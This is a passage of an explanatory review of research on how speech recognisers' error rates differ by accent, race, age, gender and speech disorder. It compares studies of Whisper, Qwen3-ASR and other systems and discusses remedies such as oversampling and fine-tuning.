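| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
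| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The minority accent had the larger setback in every dataset. The difference was statistically significant in all except the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish recordings.

The largest single setback was 65 points, for Nkore speakers, between the second large version of Whisper and Meta's MMS. The release of MMS did not affect people who kept using Whisper, and Meta built it to cover more than 1,000 languages, not to replace Whisper in English. MMS also spelled poorly. In an example given by Metzger and colleagues, it turned "have dinner engagements" into "hapdiner engagements".

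Canary-Qwen is a fairer comparison, since it ranks among the leading recognisers of English. On Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*, its error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher than the 2022 Whisper model's. It transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", while Whisper got the phrase right. A company that switched to Canary-Qwen because of its benchmark score could have made its service worse for some customers without noticing.

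### How far to trust those gaps

Metzger and colleagues chose each minority accent because it had the worst results, so their figures describe the worst case, not the typical minority accent. Among some 20 accents, one may also come last partly by chance, especially if few people represent it. ALLSTAR has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five for each, and L2-Arctic has four for each, so one person whose speech is hard to recognise can make the results for a whole accent much worse.

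The unscripted part of L2-Arctic is the weakest of the eight datasets. Its 22 speakers are all non-native speakers of English, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample to represent Mainstream US English. The 20-point gap that the paper reports for unscripted speech therefore depends on how well recognisers transcribe one person.

The test for a trend was also not very sensitive. With 16 systems, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the gap may have shrunk moderately in some of the other six datasets too. The systems are not successive versions of one product, so the gap can grow when a multilingual system follows one that specialises in English, even if the technology in general has not changed.

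Setbacks are larger for minority accents partly because their error rates are higher to begin with. If a new system makes 50% more errors for every group, a 4% error rate rises by 2 percentage points and a 20% error rate rises by 10. The setbacks in the table do make recognition worse for the speakers affected, but they don't show that new systems are proportionally less stable for minority accents.

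The study is good evidence that large gaps persisted throughout the period and that a newer system is not always better for a given accent, but weaker evidence that the gaps were not shrinking at all.

Developers rarely test for such setbacks. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the developers' technical reports, and only 12 used a test set designed with accents in mind. Four of the ten families of systems (WavLM, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual) had no such evaluation. Developers tested every family on Mainstream US English, often in several settings. In May 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added private test sets with several accents, but its default average still excludes them, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026).

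### Nine recent recognisers compared by race

Ginjala and colleagues tested fewer systems on many more recordings, about 43,000. The recordings came from Fair-Speech, whose speakers stated their ethnicity, and Common Voice, whose volunteers described their own accents. One aim was to test whether large language models, which learn mostly from standard written English, make recognition less fair.

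Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups in all nine recognisers. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Recogniser | Black | White | Asian | Highest ÷ lowest of seven groups | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | 41.6% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.6% | 4.04 | 1.77 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 3.13 | 1.09 |
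| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.47 | 2.38 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 2.28 | 1.60 |

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language-model decoders do not widen racial gaps. They base this on the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest, which ranged from 2.28 to 3.68 for the five recognisers with a pretrained language model and from 3.13 to 4.04 for the three versions of Whisper.

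However, these ratios don't always compare the same groups. Asian speakers have the lowest error rate with Whisper, and white speakers have the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The last column, calculated from the published rates, compares Black and white speakers directly, and the result is less reassuring. The ratio is 1.09 for Whisper-large-v3 but 1.35 to 3.67 for the recognisers with a pretrained language model.

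Whisper-large-v3 came close to parity mainly because its error rate for white speakers was more than three times that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was also slightly more accurate for Black speakers, but the other four recognisers with a pretrained language model had higher error rates for Black speakers than Whisper-large-v3 did. These results suggest only that adding a large language model doesn't have to make recognition worse for Black speakers, and that it doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

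On Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this surprising result to who took part, since the native speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American. Looking only at first language would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that Whisper transcribes foreign-accented speech more accurately.

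### Accents, and text that nobody spoke

On Common Voice, every recogniser had its two highest error rates for Indian and African accents. The number of recordings is in brackets.

| Recogniser | US (1,193) | England (381) | Indian (511) | African (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | 16.4% | 16.5% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 13.1% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Whisper-medium | 8.8% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 11.5% |
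| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 10.6% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 16.1% |

The order of the native accents was less predictable. Australians had a lower error rate than Americans in all nine recognisers, although there were only 98 Australian recordings. By contrast, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites earlier work in which Whisper did better on North American accents than on British and Australian ones.

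In the table, Whisper-large-v3 has an error rate of 19.0% on Indian accents, which is oddly higher than the rate for the much smaller Whisper-small. The large model substituted wrong words less often, at 8.3% of the words spoken compared with 12.9% for the small model. But it inserted more words that were not spoken, at 9.6% compared with 3.2% for the small model and 1.5% for the medium one.

Much of the inserted text was hallucinated. Of the 495 inserted words, Ginjala and colleagues classified 43% as repetition loops, 48% as function words such as "the" and "of", and 9% as invented content. For one sentence about a man named Boyd, the transcript began "the 1st day of the 1st day of" and kept repeating the phrase. Hallucinations can be harder to spot when they read naturally. When one speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper-large-v3 transcribed it as "perhaps we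 should just go and see what happens".

The evidence is weaker that Whisper-large-v3 is worse than Whisper-small for Indian speakers in general. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 9% to 44%, which includes all of Whisper-small's interval of 16% to 20%. Such a wide interval suggests that a few recordings produced most of the errors. Ginjala and colleagues allowed up to 440 tokens (words or pieces of words) per transcript, so a single loop can add hundreds of words, and a few could account for most of the 495.

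Without the repetitions and inserted function words, the error rate would be about 10%, lower than for either smaller version of Whisper. Most Indian speakers may therefore get a better transcript from the large model, while a few get nonsense, and an average error rate describes neither outcome well. If only a handful of recordings caused the spike in errors, they may have come from Indian speakers partly by chance, although the US group had more than twice as many recordings and no such spike.

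Recognisers with a pretrained language model mostly avoided the problem. On the same Indian recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 35 words and Canary-Qwen inserted 37, mostly harmless ones. Granite-Speech-8B, however, inserted 158, and 70% of those were repetition loops.

### Noise and silence

Ginjala and colleagues then damaged the recordings in four ways, each at three strengths: adding background noise, adding echo, inserting a stretch of silence, or blanking out parts of the speech.

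Heavy damage to the audio often made error rates more equal across groups, because everyone's transcripts were bad. Blanking out 30% of the speech in Fair-Speech reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest ethnic groups' error rates for all nine recognisers, but it also raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall error rate from 4.7% to 33.9%.

Milder damage could widen the gaps. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest ratio between accents on clean recordings, at 1.82, but the ratio rose to 2.96 with moderate background noise. The error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%, for Canadian accents, so testing only on clean recordings would have missed most of the gap between them.

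Adding silence to recordings had erratic effects on Whisper's error rates. A pause equal to a quarter of each recording's length raised Whisper-small's error-rate ratio between accents from 3.2 to 15, mainly because its error rate for African accents more than quadrupled. With longer pauses, the ratio fell almost to its original level. For Whisper-large-v3, a pause of 75% of the recording's length lowered the error rate for Indian accents from 19% to 14.5% but raised the rate for accents from England from 7.7% to 30.4%.

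These jumps probably come from repetition loops, which a small change in the audio can start or stop. With 51 African recordings, a few loops are enough to produce a very large ratio. The exact figures matter less than the fact that pauses, which are common in real speech, can make Whisper output words that were never spoken, even for speakers it otherwise transcribes well.

### Have the gaps shrunk?

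Metzger and colleagues report average gaps of 9 to 26 points, whereas Ginjala and colleagues found a gap of only about 2 points between Indian and US accents for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Most of the difference comes from what they compared. Metzger and colleagues averaged over 16 systems, some of them old or built for other purposes, and took the worst of up to 22 accents. Ginjala and colleagues chose popular, highly ranked recognisers and six broad accent groups. "Indian" in Common Voice covers many kinds of speaker, and people who volunteer to read English sentences online may be more fluent than average.

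Ginjala and colleagues ran all nine recognisers on the same recordings, so their results also allow a rough comparison of older and newer recognisers. Whisper-small dates from 2022, Whisper-large-v3 from 2023 and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 2026.

| Comparison | Whisper-small | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian and US accents: absolute gap | 6.1 points | 11.5 points | 2.0 points |
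| Indian and US accents: ratio | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Black and white speakers: absolute gap | 8.1 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Black and white speakers: ratio | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

From Whisper-small to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, error rates fell by about half for US accents and by more than half for the other three groups. The accent gap shrank both in percentage points and as a ratio. The racial gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio, because errors fell by a larger proportion for white speakers than for Black speakers. From Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the racial gap grew on both measures. Whether the gap appears to be closing or widening therefore depends on which recognisers are compared.

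Errors have clearly fallen for many speakers whom recognisers used to serve badly, and that matters more to a user than the ratio between groups' error rates. But the improvement has been uneven. In Mojarad and Tang's study of interviews with 223 speakers of African American English, larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with two features of the dialect: dropping "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and shortening the end of words such as "test".

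None of these results directly updates the 2020 test, because the error rates of 35% and 19% that Koenecke and colleagues reported came from long, informal interviews, whereas Fair-Speech and Common Voice contain short prompted or read speech. Recognisers can still make many errors when transcribing everyday conversation. In recordings of home-care nurses with Black and white patients, *Decoding disparities* reports an average error rate of 59% for Amazon's general service, the most accurate of the four recognisers it covers. Some of those errors are words assigned to the wrong speaker.

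### Newer systems and other languages

Speech recognition changes quickly, and these results already lag behind current systems. The newest system that Metzger and colleagues tested dates from November 2025, and Ginjala and colleagues chose their systems in February 2026. Google's Chirp 3 is the only closed commercial service in either study, so neither measures how well today's services from Amazon, Apple or Microsoft recognize different accents.

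Larger collections could make the results for neglected accents more reliable. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) covers more than 100 African accents of English from over ten countries, which is a much better basis for judging a recogniser on African accents than the 51 African recordings in Common Voice. It includes speech from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and covers open and closed systems.

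Evidence is scarcer for other languages. Metzger and colleagues point out that multilingual collections usually sort recordings by language and record little about regional varieties or the speakers' backgrounds. A recogniser's error rate for a language can therefore be published without anyone knowing whether it holds for all of that language's dialects.

The few available results suggest that the problem extends beyond English. Mojarad and Tang cite studies that found differences between groups of speakers in Dutch and Mandarin. They also cite work on Irish in which a recogniser did better on some dialects than others even though each had an equal share of the training data.

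## Are older adults, women or men, and people with speech disorders recognised less well?

Recognisers make far more errors with people who have a severe speech disorder than with other adults. They make somewhat more errors with older adults in some tests, but not in others. Some comparisons of women and men show more errors with women and others show more with men, although recent ones mostly show slightly fewer errors with women or no reliable difference.

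### Five groups of Dutch speakers

Much of the best evidence on age and gender comes from the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. JASMIN, the speech collection used for some of the results on children's reading, also includes recordings of teenagers, people over 65 and non-native speakers. Everyone did the same two tasks, reading aloud and talking to a machine, so comparisons between these groups are more reliable than comparisons between separate collections.

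Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used JASMIN in several studies. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser on about 430 hours of speech from Dutch adults and tested it alongside a small version of Whisper.

| Group | Speakers | Delft model, reading | Delft model, talking | Whisper, reading | Whisper, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
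| Native teenagers | 63 | 18.4% | 26.4% | 25.5% | 40.6% |
| Native adults over 65 | 68 | 25.7% | 37.2% | 34.1% | 50.9% |
| Native children | 71 | 35.0% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 54.5% |
| Non-native teenagers | 53 | 49.6% | 50.5% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| Non-native adults | 45 | 57.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 73.1% |

The groups come in the same order in all four columns. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) later tested 12 recognisers on JASMIN, including nine from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The largest gap they found between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 points, compared with 16.1 points between age groups and 11.7 between women and men. Each figure is the largest from many comparisons, so typical gaps are smaller.

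The gap for non-native speakers was measured mostly on beginners. Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* that 35 of the 45 non-native adults in the Netherlands were at the lowest two of the six European proficiency levels. One of the researchers also noticed that JASMIN's transcribers tended to correct children's slips but wrote down non-native adults' speech word for word, including restarts, which would make the non-native adults' reference transcripts harder to match. Zhang and colleagues found consistently smaller gaps in Flanders, where the learners had similar proficiency levels.

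### Older adults

As people age, they lose some control over the organs that produce speech. They tend to speak more slowly, pause more and articulate less clearly. These changes may explain the higher error rates of the over-65s in the table, but there are other possible causes.

JASMIN has no native speakers between their teens and 65, so researchers have to compare older adults with teenagers, the group with the lowest error rates. In the study by Feng and colleagues, older Dutch adults had error rates 4 to 5 points higher than teenagers when reading and about 8 points higher when talking to a machine. The gap between older adults from the south and north of the Netherlands was larger, at about 12 points in reading, although these groups had only 16 and 17 people. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with newer recognisers, and much smaller regional differences among children and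 teenagers. Part of the apparent effect of age may therefore come from regional accents that are weaker in younger people.

When Flemish speakers read aloud, 11 of the 12 recognisers made fewer errors with older adults than with teenagers, and six of these differences were statistically significant. The gap is reversed among speakers from the Netherlands, so ageing voices can hardly explain it.

Health is another possible cause. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, ran two versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands such as "Alexa, what time is it?". The average age was 71 for the 30 people with normal cognition, 72 for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 78 for the 25 with dementia. After adjustment for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants, the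 error rate was 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. Neither mild impairment nor age made a difference.

The study suggests that a sample of older people will have a higher error rate if it includes some with dementia than if everyone is healthy and of the same age. The people with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and both quiet speech and an unsteady voice were associated with more errors. The gap between people with and without dementia was much smaller for the larger of the two Whisper models, so some of the problem may already have gone away. The study had no younger speakers, so it doesn't show whether Whisper transcribes 75-year-olds as well as 40-year-olds.

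Error rates for older adults also depend on the speaking task. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper-large-v3 on Dutch people aged 60 and over reading sentences aloud. The error rate was 4% with capitals and punctuation counted, the same as the published figure for Dutch readers of all ages. The rate was 12%, or 6% after normalisation, for ten people aged 65 and over who talked to a chatbot about health.

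That is low for conversation, but the sample was only 11 minutes of speech. Van Dijk also made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper-large-v3's output, which probably favours that model. Other recognisers did worse, especially with short answers. When one person said "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), an earlier version of Whisper wrote the Dutch for "thank you cordially for watching and until next time".

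Age may still have some effect in healthy people. *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues, 2022) reports more errors for older members of parliament than for younger ones, among both women and men. These speakers were presumably well enough to work and used to speaking in public, but the training recordings were skewed towards younger speakers, which may explain part of the gap. When a recogniser is trained on similar speech, the difference between groups can be very small. *The development of an automatic speech recognition model using interview data* (2022) describes a recogniser trained on interviews with residents, relatives and staff in long-term care. Residents had the highest error rate, at 22.7%, but the median was 22.1%.

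Studies also define "older" differently. Van Dijk and colleagues started the older group at 60 in one set of recordings and at 65 in the other, and Feng and colleagues cite an Arabic study that compared people under and over 30. A group that starts at 65 may consist mostly of active people in their late sixties or of frail people in their eighties, and few studies report separate figures for people over 80.

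### Women and men

Even the reviews conflict on whether women or men are recognised less well. Patel and colleagues write that most studies show higher error rates for women, while Feng and colleagues write that most show lower rates for women. Feng and colleagues also list one French study twice, once as finding lower error rates for men and once as finding no difference.

The English results are also inconsistent. Tatman's 2017 test of YouTube captions found more errors for women, but the follow-up with Kasten found no difference. In the 2020 test of five commercial services, error rates were higher for men.

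The result can change with the kind of speech, even for one recogniser in one language. Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, tested Whisper on sentences read by Dutch volunteers and on programmes from the Dutch public broadcaster. The table gives the error rates of the medium-sized model.

| Recordings | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences | 7.9% | 8.8% |
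| Political programmes and news | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| Radio programmes | 20.6% | 33.1% |
| Comedy, children's programmes and informal talk shows | 36.0% | 31.2% |

Only the smallest of these gaps, the one for read sentences, is statistically significant. It comes from 635 people. The radio figures come from four programmes, so a few hard-to-recognise voices or noisy segments could produce a large gap.

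Raes and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, but this depends on the measure. In read speech, the absolute gap between the two groups' error rates was 1.1 points for the second-smallest model and 0.7 for the largest. The ratio between them rose from 1.03 to 1.10 because both error rates fell steeply.

Statistical methods also affect whether studies find significant gaps. On the Dutch part of JASMIN, Feng and colleagues found significant gender gaps in six of 20 comparisons, five of them favouring women or girls. Zhang and colleagues tested newer recognisers, included Flemish speakers, and found only one significant gap in 240 comparisons. They corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes chance findings less likely but also makes modest real gaps harder to detect.

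Zhang and colleagues conclude that most current recognisers work equally well for women and men. That conclusion calls for some caution, because nearly all 96 comparisons among native teenagers and older adults leaned towards better recognition of women and girls. These comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, since all 12 recognisers transcribed the same people. Among non-native children reading aloud in Flanders, most recognisers did better with boys.

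In the Finnish results reported by Virkkunen and colleagues, the recogniser had lower error rates for women than for men, even though women supplied only 22% of its training utterances. A shortage of women's voices in training data can't explain that difference, though it could explain why some other recognisers do worse with women.

Speaking style is a more promising explanation. Black men's heavier use of dialect may account for much of their higher error rate in the 2020 test. In the Finnish parliament, men with at least a master's degree had lower error rates than other men, while education made no difference for women. The official transcripts used as the reference also replace colloquial forms with standard ones, so speakers who use more colloquial Finnish get higher error rates even when the software transcribes them exactly. If women in these recordings spoke closer to the standard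 language, they would have an advantage that has little to do with the pitch of their voices. None of these studies directly tests whether speaking style explains the difference between women and men.

An uneven mix of women and men can also distort a comparison of age groups. Women make up 45 of the 68 older Dutch adults in JASMIN but only 31 of the 63 teenagers. On read speech, one of Feng and colleagues' recognisers had an error rate 5.3 points lower for older women than for older men. With equal numbers of women and men, the older group's average error rate would rise by almost a point, and its gap with teenagers would grow from 3.9 points to nearly 5.

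### Stuttering

About 1% of people stutter. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, cite earlier research that found error rates three to four times higher for stuttered speech than for other speech. In their own test of Whisper, the error rate was about twice as high for stuttered speech.

The study used 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. Sridhar, who stutters, transcribed the stuttered clips twice, once with every repeated word and "um" and once without them.

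| Recogniser | Fluent clips | Stuttered clips, full transcript | Stuttered clips, cleaned transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 23.4% | 43.5% | 48.9% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 23.0% | 41.4% | 42.0% |

The ratio is lower than in the earlier research partly because the fluent clips also have a high error rate. Sridhar and Wu attribute that high rate to the clips being short, which gives Whisper little context. The gap of 18 percentage points in the full transcripts for the newer version would mean a ratio of about 3.6 if the fluent error rate were 7%. The two sets of results may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

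These figures describe moments of stuttering, not people who stutter. At the newer version's rates, someone who stutters in a fifth of their clips would have an overall error rate of about 27%, only 4 percentage points above the rate for fluent clips.

Accuracy also depends on the type of stutter. Both versions of Whisper did worst with repeated sounds, as in "j-j-just", and relatively well with repeated words. Whisper-large-v2 could write a stutter out as "j-j-j-j-j-just", while Whisper-large-v3 wrote "just". As with children's mispronunciations, which transcript is better depends on its purpose. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, want people who stutter to control how transcripts show their speech.

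Stuttering can also trigger hallucinations. Whisper-large-v2 hallucinated in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. For Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 2.9% and 0.9%. In clips with repeated sounds, the rates were 22.6% for v2 and 6.9% for v3. Some of the invented text was degrading. For example, Whisper-large-v3 wrote "oink" six times when one speaker stuttered on the word "earth".

The true hallucination rates may be higher, because Sridhar and Wu mainly checked clips whose transcripts changed substantially between two runs or contained at least five extra words. They could have missed short hallucinations that were the same in both runs.

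### Dysarthria

Severe dysarthria causes much larger problems. Zhang and colleagues tested their 12 recognisers on 3.7 hours of speech from a 35-year-old Dutch man with this condition. Whisper-large-v3 had the lowest error rate, at more than 75%. Google's Chirp 2 had been the most accurate of the 12 on JASMIN, so a clinic choosing by average accuracy would have picked it, but it had the highest error rate on this man's speech, partly because it hallucinated.

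Dysarthria varies widely in cause and severity, so one man can't represent everyone who has it, but other tests also show very high error rates in severe cases. Zhang and colleagues cite rates of 78% to 89% for three commercial services in 2019. They also cite a more recent test by Alsayegh and Masood, in which eight commercial services had rates of 49% to 65% on severely dysarthric English. The English speakers were reading aloud, while the Dutch recordings included some spontaneous speech, on which almost all the recognisers had higher error rates.

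People also struggle with dysarthric speech. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) compared human listeners with three recognisers on recordings of one severely dysarthric speaker. Both the listeners and the recognisers got more than 70% of the words wrong on average. Recognisers fine-tuned on that person's speech did better than the listeners, although their error rates still exceeded 23%. The recordings evidently contained usable information that the listeners missed.

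### Updates and settings

Users of a commercial service often cannot control when its recogniser changes. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg tested Microsoft's Dutch service on JASMIN in June 2024 and again in July 2025. The newer version was worse in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered five speaker groups, two tasks and two varieties of Dutch. Microsoft's separate Flemish service hardly changed.

The gap between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed in three of the four tests of the Dutch service. In two of those three, it narrowed only because error rates rose for both groups and rose more for the teenagers.

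How researchers prepare recordings can change the results as much as an update. Zhang and colleagues cut the JASMIN recordings into single utterances and got error rates of 23.0% to 37.4% for Whisper-large-v2. An earlier study used recordings several minutes long and got 13.3% to 20.5%. When Zhang and colleagues joined their clips back together, the average rate fell by 12.2 points, more than most of the age gaps reported above. The earlier study also found Whisper did better with women, while Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference for the same version.

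### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the findings from the best supported to the least.

| Finding | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More errors with severe dysarthria | Robust | The gaps are very large in every test, though few people took part |
| More errors in stuttered speech | Robust | Studies agree on the direction, but the ratio depends on the recordings |
| More errors for beginners in Dutch | Robust | All 12 recent recognisers show it in the Netherlands, with smaller gaps in Flanders |
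| More errors for older adults | Mixed | The gap varies with region, health and task, and sometimes reverses |
| Fewer errors for women | Mixed | Recent results lean this way, but many gaps are small or uncertain |
| More errors with dementia | Thin | The gap is clear, but it comes from one set of read commands |
| No extra errors with mild cognitive impairment | Thin | Only 28 people with the condition took part |

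## Why do the gaps arise, and what narrows them?

The best-known cause of a gap is a shortage of training speech from the group, and adding more has brought some of the largest measured improvements. Methods designed to equalise error rates have had more mixed results. A remedy is most useful if it doesn't reduce accuracy for other groups, also works on new recordings, and doesn't require developers to know each speaker's age, accent or ethnicity. Few of the remedies tested so far meet all three conditions.

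### Too little speech from a group

Training repeatedly adjusts a recogniser to reduce its errors on the training recordings. If a group supplies 1% of the recordings, errors on that group's speech have little influence on the adjustments.

Meta's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022) reports on four recognisers that the company trained from scratch, some on audiobooks and others on public social media videos. Training on audiobooks led to larger gaps between groups. Meta suggests this may be because a small number of people read the audiobooks in controlled conditions, while the videos contain many kinds of speakers, accents and background sounds.

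Amazon's Alexa team reported an early test of remedies in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The team had no demographic information about individual users, so it used postal areas. It looked for areas where at least 75% of residents belonged to the same census category, and chose the category with the poorest recognition, which the team doesn't name. That category's 431 areas supplied only 0.8% of the training speech.

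The first remedy was oversampling. A stronger recogniser transcribed extra recordings from these areas, which raised their share of the training speech to 9%. The second was an extra input indicating whether the speaker was in one of the areas. The table shows, in relative terms, how much higher the error rate was in these areas than elsewhere and how each remedy changed the error rates.

| Recogniser | Excess error rate in these areas | Change in these areas | Change elsewhere |
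|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | – | – |
| Oversampling | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Area as an input | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

Oversampling cut the gap by 17.9%, and using the area as an input cut it by 31.6%. If the original error rates had been 15.6% in these areas and 10% elsewhere, the second method would have changed them to about 14.1% and 10.2%. That is a good tradeoff, but most of the gap remains. The figures are somewhat uncertain because the test set had only two hours of speech from these areas.

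Combining the remedies brought no further gain, probably because postal areas are a poor guide to how people speak. When Dheram and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the extra recordings to the group. The recogniser had therefore received the same label for people who spoke quite differently.

Fine-tuning on a varied collection doesn't necessarily narrow gaps either. Meta fine-tuned recognisers on Casual Conversations, a set of unscripted videos of paid participants in the United States, and found no significant reduction in the gaps between groups. This may be because training on speech from every group can reduce everyone's errors by a similar amount.

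Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in a study of accents. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 hours of conversations covering 26 accent groups. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the largest Whisper model's mean error rate from 58.3% to 26.7%, and narrowed the gap between the accents with the lowest and highest error rates from 114 percentage points to 30.

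A gap of 114 points means that the error rate for some accent exceeded 100%, so Whisper must have inserted many words that nobody said. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from stopping these hallucinations. The training and test recordings also came from the same collection, so Whisper may partly have learned that collection's recording conditions and transcription style.

With the medium version of SeamlessM4T, a multilingual system from Meta, the same kind of fine-tuning lowered the mean error rate from 67.2% to 40.5% but widened the gap from 42.5 to 50.8 points. Extra data can therefore help some accents much more than others, though most people would accept that trade-off.

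Adding speech from one group does not necessarily make recognition worse for another. Patel and colleagues cite research in which a training set with more women than men made recognition worse for men only when it contained no men at all. Lin and colleagues report that Koudounas and colleagues collected more speech from the subgroups with the most errors, which narrowed the gap with the worst subgroup more than adding all the available data did.

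Some developers look for suitable speech in recordings they already have. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) uses a classifier to find speech with a particular accent. The first version of the classifier never identified Irish or Scottish accents correctly, because it had too few training examples. A version that started from a recogniser trained on YouTube speech did better on almost every accent. Lin and colleagues report that fine-tuning on Indian-accented speech found by such a classifier lowered the error rate for Indian accents.

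Artificial speech is a less reliable substitute. In another study reviewed by Lin and colleagues, Klumpp and colleagues converted American recordings into seven non-native accents while keeping each speaker's voice. Recognition improved only for the imitated accents, and one recogniser got worse on some accents.

### Faulty transcripts

Training recordings need accurate transcripts, and these may be harder to get for the groups that need them most. In Amazon's study, three people independently transcribed each test recording. All three transcripts differed for 26.2% of the recordings from the poorly recognised areas, compared with 16.9% elsewhere. Dheram and colleagues suggest that the transcribers were less familiar with speech from those areas. Lin and colleagues recommend involving people from the community, who are less likely to "correct" a dialect or misunderstand it.

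Faulty transcripts can make a recogniser worse while its test results improve. dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2* is a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet fine-tuned on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, whose speakers have conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. Many of the project's transcripts began with the interview question in square brackets, but the question was not in the audio because the speakers had seen it on a screen. These recordings made up 31% of the training speech.

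The first release of the fine-tuned model learned to write out these unspoken questions. Its error rate appeared to be 13.46% because the reference transcripts contained the same questions, but with corrected references it was 22.29%. On a separate test, fine-tuning raised the error rate from the original Parakeet's 17.45% to 32.08%.

dys-asr then removed the questions and trained the model again. The error rate fell to 11.51%, compared with 24.62% for the original Parakeet on the same recordings. The correction probably accounts for most of the improvement over the first release, but dys-asr also left out training recordings longer than 30 seconds and did not test the two changes separately.

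### Unfamiliar sounds and grammar

Even a large training set may contain few examples of a particular accent or dialect. Mojarad and Tang argue that recognition fails where a speaker's pronunciation, rhythm, vocabulary or grammar differs from what the recogniser has learned. For African American English, several researchers consider pronunciation the main cause, partly because Koenecke and colleagues found gaps on identical phrases.

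To identify the sounds responsible, Scott and colleagues marked eleven pronunciation features in their recordings from Washington State and counted how often each coincided with an error. Two vowel features stood out for Black speakers: pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, which many Americans no longer do, and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. Some services wrote "cot" when a speaker said "caught". They conclude that differences in pronunciation, especially of vowels, are the main source of the gaps.

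The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Apple's service made 1,854 errors with the Black speakers, and only 13 of them coincided with any of the three features for which the study gives counts. White speakers also pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently almost as often as Black speakers did, 4.0 times per person compared with 4.3. Everyone read words inside the same fixed sentence, so the study shows that gaps can arise even when grammar is the same, but it couldn't compare the effects of pronunciation and grammar.

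Context can make up for some differences in pronunciation. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) compares a recogniser with and without a separate language model. The language model reduced errors, and its effect was larger for words ending in "-ing" than for words whose final consonants speakers may shorten, such as "test". But features of the dialect led to more errors even with the language model.

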